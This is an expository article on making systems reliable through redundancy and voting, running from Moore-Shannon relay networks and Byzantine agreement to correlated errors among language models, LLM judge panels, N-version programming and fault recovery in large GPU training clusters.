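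Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough unreliable relays, properly arranged, can also form a reliable circuit. A relay is an electrically controlled switch, and it can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. Suppose each kind of failure happens 10% of the time. Two relays wired in series conduct only if both close, and two such pairs wired in parallel conduct if either pair does. This network of four relays fails to conduct 3.6% of the time when it should, and conducts 2% of the time when it should not. Replacing each relay with a copy of the network takes 16 relays and cuts the two rates to 0.5% and 0.08%.

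The relay network has no separate vote counter because its wiring combines the relays' outputs. Four relays in this arrangement reduce both kinds of error only if each relay's probability of closing is above a threshold of about 62% when it should close and below that threshold when it should stay open. The calculation also assumes that the wires are perfect and the relays fail independently.

Later theorists also called for many extra parts. Gács (1986) argues that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, because stored information decays during a computation and needs active maintenance.

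In a system of AI agents, the counter is often a few lines of ordinary code that compare short strings, and its error rate is negligible compared with a model's. But some designs use another language model to decide which answers match or which one should win. If that model errs on 0.5% of its decisions, the error rate per step in the 100-step example is about 0.53% instead of 0.03%, and the success rate falls from 97% to 59%. Improving the three attempts would barely help, because nearly all the errors come from the model doing the counting.

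Von Neumann's results depend on parts failing independently, and he called his own version of that assumption unrealistic. A part's chance of failing may vary with its inputs, history and surroundings, and may differ between parts. Independence is even harder to assume for copies of a language model, since they tend to get the same questions wrong.

### Agreement without a trusted counter

Another way to avoid relying on one counter is to have every participant count the votes itself. This works only if they all count the same votes, but a component with a Byzantine failure may send different votes to different participants. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport disproved the general assumption that three processors could tolerate one such fault.

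To see why three processors are too few, call them A, B and C, and suppose C sends its value as 1 to A and as 2 to B. When A and B exchange the values they received, A cannot tell whether C sent inconsistent values or B is misreporting what C sent. B likewise cannot tell whether the fault lies with C or A. More rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty processor can keep the messages it sends to each of the others consistent with its earlier ones.

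When one of four processors is faulty, two rounds of messages are enough for the others to agree. Each processor first sends its value to the other three, and then each passes on what it heard. Each then has three reports of every other processor's value and records the majority, or an agreed default if no two reports match. Pease and colleagues prove that tolerating f arbitrary failures takes at least 3f + 1 participants, and their general procedure uses f + 1 rounds. If a single trusted counter tallied votes on a two-way choice, 2f + 1 voters would be enough, because the correct ones would outnumber the faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement still requires 3f + 1 participants, even for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

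The bound disappears if participants sign their messages in a way that exposes any alteration. A faulty participant can then misstate its own value or stay silent, but it can't misreport what someone else sent, and the others can reach agreement however many faults there are. In many applications where faults are accidental, the signature doesn't have to resist deliberate forgery, so any code that suitably scrambles the data is enough. A majority vote on the agreed values still requires more correct participants than faulty ones.

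The agreement procedure guarantees only that all correct participants end up with the same list of values, and that each correct participant's own value appears on it unchanged. The entries for faulty participants may be arbitrary, as long as all correct participants record the same ones. A participant counts as correct if it follows the procedure and reports the value it holds, even if that value is false.

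Suppose seven agents use such a procedure, which allows for two faulty members. Of the five that follow it properly, three have the right answer to a factual question and two have made an ordinary mistake. If the two faulty agents back the mistaken answer, it wins by four votes to three. The procedure has still worked as designed, because all five agents that follow it record the same result.

Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define "bad plan" because they found it hard to do. They observe that when the choice is between attack and retreat, traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That argument is reasonable for matters of judgment, but it does not apply to questions with one right answer.

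### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied step-by-step voting to a very long task for language models, the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests that the researchers cite, leading models had a high success rate up to five or six disks, but it fell sharply to zero beyond that.

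Their system, MAKER, makes a new model call for each move. The prompt contains the positions of all the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The model returns its move and the new positions, which go into the next prompt. Each prompt omits the rest of the run's history, so prompts do not grow longer and earlier mistakes cannot lower later accuracy in the way Sinha and colleagues observed.

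MAKER samples answers to a step until one answer has k more votes than any other, so easy steps finish quickly and disputed ones get more attempts. At an error rate of 1%, requiring a two-vote lead fails on about 0.01% of steps and takes 2.04 attempts on average, while a fixed three-attempt vote fails on 0.03%.

The mathematics is that of the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about two players who bet until one has won all the other's money. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. With p again as the error rate of one attempt, the wrong answer wins the vote on a step with probability:

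p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The chance of completing n steps without an error is therefore:

success = (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)^(−n)

When k is 1, there is no real vote, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. Each increase of 1 in k multiplies the odds of a wrong result on a step by p / (1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 1%. Over a million steps at that error rate, a lead of two votes gives practically no chance of success, a lead of three gives a 36% chance, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance.

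Each extra vote has such a large effect that k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to n × ln(n). The table shows the formulas' results for a target of 95% success.

| Error rate of one attempt | Lead needed for a million steps | Average attempts per step | Lead needed for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
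| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 59 |

When the model is fairly accurate, making a task a thousand times as long raises the lead that the winning answer needs at each step by only one to three votes. The computation needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half, where no lead is large enough.

The amount of computing needed also depends on how finely the designer splits the task. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two attempts would agree only when every move matched, and correct series would be rare. The expected amount of computing rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. By the researchers' formula, a model with a 1% error rate would need about 17,000 times as much computing to reach the same reliability if it made 1,000 moves per call instead of one.

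MAKER also discards suspect answers before the vote. In early tests, the researchers used a program to repair badly formatted answers and recover what the model probably meant. They then noticed that answers that broke the format or were unusually long often contained confused reasoning about the puzzle. In one sample, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. For the full run, the system discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or had a formatting mistake, and asked the model again.

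Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The filters did more to reduce the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run should have contained one or two such steps at most. Without the filters there were many more, especially with the repair program in use. A malformed answer was a warning that the model was confused, and repairing it removed the warning and let the answer count as a vote.

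Meyerson and colleagues chose a model by estimating what the whole task would cost with each candidate. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, made the fewest errors per step. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which has no such training, made more errors but was by far the cheapest of the commercial models, even with the voting needed to correct them. When the winning answer had to lead by three votes, GPT-4.1-mini completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

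Three votes settled most steps, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the researchers reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 illegally. Two of these answers proposed the same bad move but wrote the resulting positions differently, so the software counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes against the correct answer. The correct answer still kept pulling ahead when the researchers drew more samples.

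### How far the result reaches

This was one successful run, so it does not measure how often the system would succeed. The falling number of undecided steps is better evidence that the method behaves as the formula predicts, since it comes from a million separate votes, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well.

The puzzle's solution was known in advance. Every prompt contained the rule for the next move, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can make one. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test long execution. Knowing the solution let them measure the error rate on a random sample of steps and set k before paying for the full run. Someone automating an insurance claim or a software project would first have to find out which answers were correct, and on many steps that might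 take an expert.

The steps were also nearly equal in difficulty, and the error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. Steps in real tasks often vary more. In the earlier example of 99 easy steps and one that the agent gets wrong half the time, voting three times on every step raises the success rate from 45% to 50%. More votes raise it no further, because the agent is no more likely to be right than wrong on the hard step. Meyerson and colleagues warn that one step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long process fail. A small pilot may miss such a step. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times, yet the full run contained step 10,241.

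Each move had one correct answer that fitted on a line or two, so the software could compare answers exactly. The researchers suggest that a language model could judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. This would extend voting to other tasks, but the votes would again be counted by something that can make mistakes. Each new call also needed only the current state of the puzzle, which was 20 numbers arranged on three pegs. By contrast, an agent halfway through a software project may depend on thousands of lines of code and on unrecorded decisions.

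Voting protects the choice of an action better than its execution, because a proposed action is only text until it wins the vote. An agent can draft a payment three times and vote on the drafts, but it cannot repeat the payment itself and keep the best result.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step toward tasks without a ready-made plan by having agents multiply large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve directly. The model found the decomposition itself, and agents voted by judging between candidates instead of by producing matching answers. As the researchers raised the number of votes required, accuracy reached 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. Multiplication still has a single correct answer and well-known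 ways of breaking it down, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that lacks either.

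## Why copies of a model fail together

Voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy of a model makes. A shared-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail together. For copies of a language model, the cause may be a gap in the training data, an ambiguous instruction or an outdated document that every copy reads.

A simple model divides each component's errors into two parts. A fraction c of the error rate p comes from causes that affect every component at once, and the rest strikes each component independently. A three-way vote then fails whenever the shared cause occurs. Otherwise, it fails only if at least two attempts happen to err on the same step. When p is small:

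failure rate of the vote ≈ cp + 3((1 − c)p)²

Suppose that 30% of the errors are shared between copies of the agent that errs on 1% of its steps. Voting cuts the independent errors from 0.7% of steps to about 0.015% but leaves the shared 0.3%. The agent then completes a 100-step task about 73% of the time, compared with 37% without voting and 97% with voting if all errors were independent. More voters can remove only the remaining 0.015%, so they can't raise the success rate above about 74%.

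| Share of errors common to all attempts | Success over 100 steps, three votes | Success over 100 steps, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 90% |
| 30% | 73% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 100% | 37% | 37% |

In longer tasks, an even smaller fraction of shared errors is enough to limit reliability. With independent errors, requiring a lead of four votes gave this agent a 99% chance of completing a million steps. If one error in 10,000 were shared, no number of votes could raise that chance above 37%.

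Researchers usually measure sharing by the correlation between two components' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the components fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. In the model above, ρ is roughly equal to c. A standard formula converts it into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. At a correlation of ρ, no number of attempts is worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, or about 3.3 here.

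The number of effective votes measures how much the vote share varies by chance, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the majority vote still converges on the right answer as voters are added, if shared influences never make the voters more likely to be wrong than right. In that case, correlation only slows the improvement. The questions that most voters get wrong limit how accurate voting can be.

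### Programs written by different people

Engineers met this problem in ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and takes a majority vote. The case for the method rested on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

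Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

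Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from their separate failure rates if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Using two universities did not prevent the overlap, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

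Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer checked for only one of these values. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. That mistake made programs fail together on only eight tests, so programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs.

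The experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

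### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Their model gives each input a difficulty θ, the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs:

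chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs in any realistic application differ in difficulty, so independently written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

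Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails 0.5% of the time. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. Adding more voters would not help on the inputs where half the programs fail.

The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts by one language model. Each attempt is sampled independently, but a question the model usually gets wrong is hard on every attempt.

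Programs from different sources may find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input for two kinds of program, the formula becomes:

chance that both fail = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two kinds of program tend to fail on the same inputs, and they then fail together more often than independent programs would. If it is negative, they fail together less often. Diversity can still reduce joint failures when the covariance is positive, as long as the programs do not fail on exactly the same inputs.

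In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Even so, having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group.

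If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure, so shared errors removed much of the potential benefit. The benefit was also uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures, but the others averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single program had.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, believed that ambiguity had caused none of their common faults. The disagreement matters in practice because rewriting an unclear passage is cheaper than commissioning more programs and may remove errors that extra programs would repeat.

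### How often models repeat each other's mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They compared pairs among 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and among 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford.

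When two models on Hugging Face both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if wrong answers were random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Some of the agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, but errors shared for that reason harm a vote among models as much as errors with any other shared cause.

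Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with information on architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. This is a problem for designers, who would normally build a panel from the best models available. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the ways their ratings differed from human ratings were also correlated.

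Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that a system that selects one of several models' answers fails at least as often as all the models fail on the same question. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study failed on 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy on the full set. Because 17 is a small count, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the failure rate of 3.0% to 8.1%.

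Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence predicts. With those same figures, all three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In Chen's data, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. A designer therefore has to count joint failures directly.

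### Judges that share the errors they grade

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by using the most accurate model from each company to judge the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, sometimes by a large margin for models from its own company. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked them wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly.

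Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel. On two related tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

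All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore advises overseers to treat unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and the simulation to item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item. An item that people find easy may still be hard for every model, so this result does not rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

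*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models as judges on 400 pairs of responses, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three picked the better response about 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on the same pairs.

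Wrong labels in the answer key may account for part of this correlation, because every judge that gives the right answer then appears to make the same error. If 2% of the labels were wrong, three judges with 92% measured accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.2 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on open-weight judges, which make many more errors of their own. Wrong labels would distort the correlation more for the leading models, though a 2% rate of wrong labels would still not account for a correlation of 0.56.

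More elaborate ways of counting votes recover little of the loss. Kohli found that established methods of weighting judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues tested two rules that rank verdicts by how much independent support they have, and neither consistently beat a simple majority vote.

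### What the components share

Two components can have several causes of failure in common, and a change that removes one may leave the others in place.

| What the components share | Example of a shared error | A change that may separate the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A misconception that every run repeats | A different model |
| Training data | A false claim that many websites repeat | A source outside the models, such as a measurement |
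| Prompt | An ambiguous request that every agent reads the same way | A clearer request, or a second one written separately |
| Tools or documents | A wrong price in a database that every agent consults | A second database |

Running the same model again changes only the random sampling. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) asked 28 models to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. When they sampled the same model three times, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a vote of three was hardly better than one attempt. Between models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. These figures estimate the correlation in the models' underlying judgments, which is generally higher than the correlation in right and wrong answers that Kohli and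 Hossain report. In Chen's data, the same models had a correlation of 0.78 in underlying judgments and 0.53 in right and wrong answers.

Meyerson and colleagues solved the million-step puzzle by sampling one model repeatedly. This seems to conflict with the result above, but most of the model's errors on the puzzle were random slips. When models judge whether a claim is true, they more often repeat the same mistake. A designer can find out which kind of error is more common by rerunning the questions the model got wrong.

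Changing the prompt has done little to stop copies of a model from failing together. *Model Capability Dominates* tested a plan to give each attempt its own strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, and concluded that the idea was wrong. Hossain and colleagues had judges either compare two responses or score each one separately. On their main dataset, judges that shared a prompt style were no more correlated than judges that did not. Changing the prompt helps more when the prompt caused the error, as when a managing agent gives its whole team a garbled brief.

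Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies or families makes their errors less correlated. In Chen's study, the average error correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set, the gap was only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more correlated within families on one dataset but less correlated on another. Buying from several companies protects against an outage at one of them, but that does not show that the models' errors differ.

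A panel with many members from one model family can give that family too much influence. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, proposes taking a vote within each family, then counting each family's result as one vote. This works best when the families differ in size, errors are more similar within families than between them, and every family is usually right.

Even a different type of system may share a language model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models made correlated grading errors. Possible causes included shared training, overly literal reading of the instructions, reluctance to award top marks, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct grades. The data were not enough to tell these causes apart.

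Changing the model does not remove errors in documents that agents share. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that giving each agent a different subset of the evidence avoided herding and encouraged more substantial revisions than giving all of them the same material. However, each agent then works from less information. Even with separate documents, agents that read one another's answers can converge through persuasion.

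### When a weaker but different model is worth adding

Adding weaker models to a majority vote improves it if they overturn more of a strong model's wrong answers than its right ones. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a designer adds two weaker models whose errors are independent of the strong model's and of each other's. The weaker models overturn a wrong answer from the strong model when both of them are right, and a right answer when both of them are wrong.

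| Error rate of each weaker model | Answers rescued | Answers damaged | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 30% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 13.2% |

When models err independently, a majority vote between a strong model that errs on 10% of questions and two weaker models that each err on 20% has an error rate of 7.2%. Replacing the weaker models with two exact copies of the strong one would leave the error rate at 10%. If the weaker models each err on more than 25% of questions, the vote is less accurate than the strong model alone. The weaker models also have to differ from each other. If both always fail on the same 20% of questions, they outvote the strong model whenever it is right on those questions, and the vote's error rate rises to 20%.

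*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) uses the same division into rescue and damage to predict whether adding a weaker model to a stronger one will help, and how much weight the weaker model's vote should have. If only two models vote and ties always go to the stronger one, the weaker one can't change the result unless the vote also uses some measure of confidence.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) suggests that mixing models helps most when they are about equally good overall but strong on different kinds of task. Leading models are often strong on the same kinds. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best group of three from the top five was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

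Hossain and colleagues tested the opposite approach by adding their five open-weight judges to six leading ones. The correlation between the two groups was only 0.07, and the additions raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same 400 pairs of responses, the vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading judges were barely better than the others, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. Adding the weaker models to that trio was worthwhile only where the trio's accuracy was low.

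A designer can estimate rescues and damage from a sample of questions with trusted answers before paying for another model on every request. The sample has to resemble the real work, since a model that rescues answers on one kind of question may damage them on another. If voting shows no gain on the sample, a different model may still be useful for flagging possible errors. In the example above, a single weaker model with a 25% error rate would disagree with the strong one on 30% of questions, and those disagreements would include three-quarters of the strong model's errors. The designer would have to decide whether catching those errors is worth reviewing nearly a third of the answers.

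## Hardware faults in training and running large models

Chips usually fail more independently than copies of a model do, but failures are still frequent in training because developers train large models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) at once. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. In synchronous training, the usual method, every GPU must finish one small adjustment of the model (a step) before any of them can start the next, so one failed GPU stops the whole run.

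### When every machine must work

The chance that all the machines in a cluster survive the next hour is the product of their separate chances, so their failure rates add. If each machine fails once every M hours on average, a cluster of N machines has a failure every M / N hours on average.

*FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or roughly 9 to 11 years, as the typical time between failures for one GPU. At that rate, one GPU would fail every five or six hours in a cluster of 16,384. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on that many GPUs, according to *MoFa* (2025), and the run stopped more often than that because other hardware and software failed too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90% of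 its time on useful training.

The failure rate per machine can change as clusters grow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger Meta clusters. The first, with about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 2.6 hours if each server holds eight GPUs. The Llama 3 rate works out at 3.8, which would have interrupted this cluster every 1.6 hours. Faulty GPU arithmetic had been the most common cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth after Meta fixed specific defects and removed malfunctioning GPUs. Useful training time was 95% to 97%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% over three months on a smaller cluster of 9,600 GPUs.

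At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one passage and production data in another. If their figure is right, the failure rate per server nearly tripled. The 100,000-GPU cluster spans several buildings and depends on more network equipment, which may account for part of the increase. Dividing the average time between failures for one server by the number of servers gives a reasonable first guess for a larger cluster, but only if its machines and network are as reliable as the smaller cluster's.

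### Saving and restarting

A failed training run can resume from a checkpoint. The cluster saves checkpoints at intervals, each containing the model's weights, the running averages that control its updates, and its place in the training data. After a failure, operators replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint on every GPU, and repeat the work done since then. Training is easy to rewind because it changes nothing outside the cluster, whereas restoring a checkpoint cannot undo an email or payment that an agent has already sent.

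Frequent saves take time away from training, but with infrequent saves each failure destroys more work. Let C be the time a save takes, T the time between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving uses a share C / T of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it costs T / 2 of repeated work, and this happens once every M. The total is therefore about:

lost share of time = C / T + T / (2M)

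The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

best interval = √(2 × C × M)

Young's approximation, which John Young published in 1974, estimates the best interval between saves as the square root of twice the save time multiplied by the average time between failures. If a save takes one minute and failures come every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

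| Time between saves | Time spent saving | Time spent repeating lost work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 40 minutes | 2.5% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.1% | 17.8% |

Halving or doubling the best interval adds less than three percentage points, so operators need only a rough idea of the failure rate. Restarting after a failure takes the same time whatever the interval, so it does not affect the choice. The formula assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate and that saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures.

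Those assumptions become doubtful in the largest clusters. With a failure every 18 minutes and a one-minute save, the best interval between saves is six minutes, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost work take up a third of the time. Getting the lost time back to about 10% would require saves of about six seconds. That is difficult because checkpoints are very large, and *FFTrainer* warns that the network carrying them to storage can become a bottleneck.

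### Spare machines and training without the failed ones

Restarting can take more time than saving checkpoints. Salpekar and colleagues measured the delays when a whole cluster restarts. Finding a replacement machine can take up to five minutes if the job gives up all its GPUs and requests them again, but much less if operators keep a few spares running. The GPUs must then reconnect with one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart takes several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

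Even with spares, a restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The true share would be lower because the cluster also has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint.

Large runs already train several copies of a model at once, and Meta's solution relies on this. Each copy, or replica, occupies thousands of GPUs and works on its own share of the data. It uses that data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that show how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. At the end of each training step, the replicas add up their gradients and each applies the same total to its own weights, so they stay identical.

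When a GPU fails under the new system, only its replica goes offline, and the others continue. Meta uses 10 to 20 replicas, so the cluster temporarily loses 5% to 10% of its capacity. Smaller replicas would reduce that loss, but each must hold a complete copy of the model's state, so having more of them takes more memory.

To catch up without delaying the healthy replicas, the repaired replica copies their state from the end of the previous step while they compute the next one. It then contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged. Every replica applies that total, so the repaired one ends the step with the same weights as the others.

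Salpekar and colleagues report that this method cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3 on 98,000 GPUs and raised useful training time from 44% to 80%. It also makes the interval between checkpoints much less important, because the cluster needs a stored checkpoint only when the entire system restarts. The cluster writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If each failure sent the whole run back to the last checkpoint, a cluster that failed every 18 minutes would make little progress.

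When training continues without a replica, some steps use less data than others. Meta tested how this affects the model using only 256 GPUs and extrapolated to the full cluster. Progress was less steady after failures, but the final quality did not change significantly.

These figures do not show which recovery method is best, partly because ByteDance's 97% comes from a cluster a tenth of the size. *MeCeFO* (2025) warns that the redundancy in existing methods can substantially slow training. *FailBench* (2026) sets out to test eight recovery methods on seven ways of dividing the work. It says no earlier study had compared the methods on the same cluster with the same schedule of failures.

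### How one chip's errors reach every copy

A GPU can also keep running but return wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. Common causes are wear in older chips and manufacturing defects that testing missed. Some defects produce errors only under certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, so a chip can pass its tests and fail later. Most large systems use memory with error-correcting codes, which repair small errors in stored data but do not detect mistakes in arithmetic.

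Wrong numbers from one faulty chip spread to every replica of the model through the shared gradients. Suppose 1,000 replicas calculate a gradient of about 0.01 for some weight, but a faulty chip in one of them returns 100,000. The average is then about 100 instead of 0.01, and every replica changes its weight accordingly. A majority vote can't identify the error because the replicas work on different data, so even their correct gradients differ. Comparing the replicas' weights afterwards doesn't expose it either, since they all apply the same wrong update and stay identical. If the cluster then saves a checkpoint, it saves the wrong weights.

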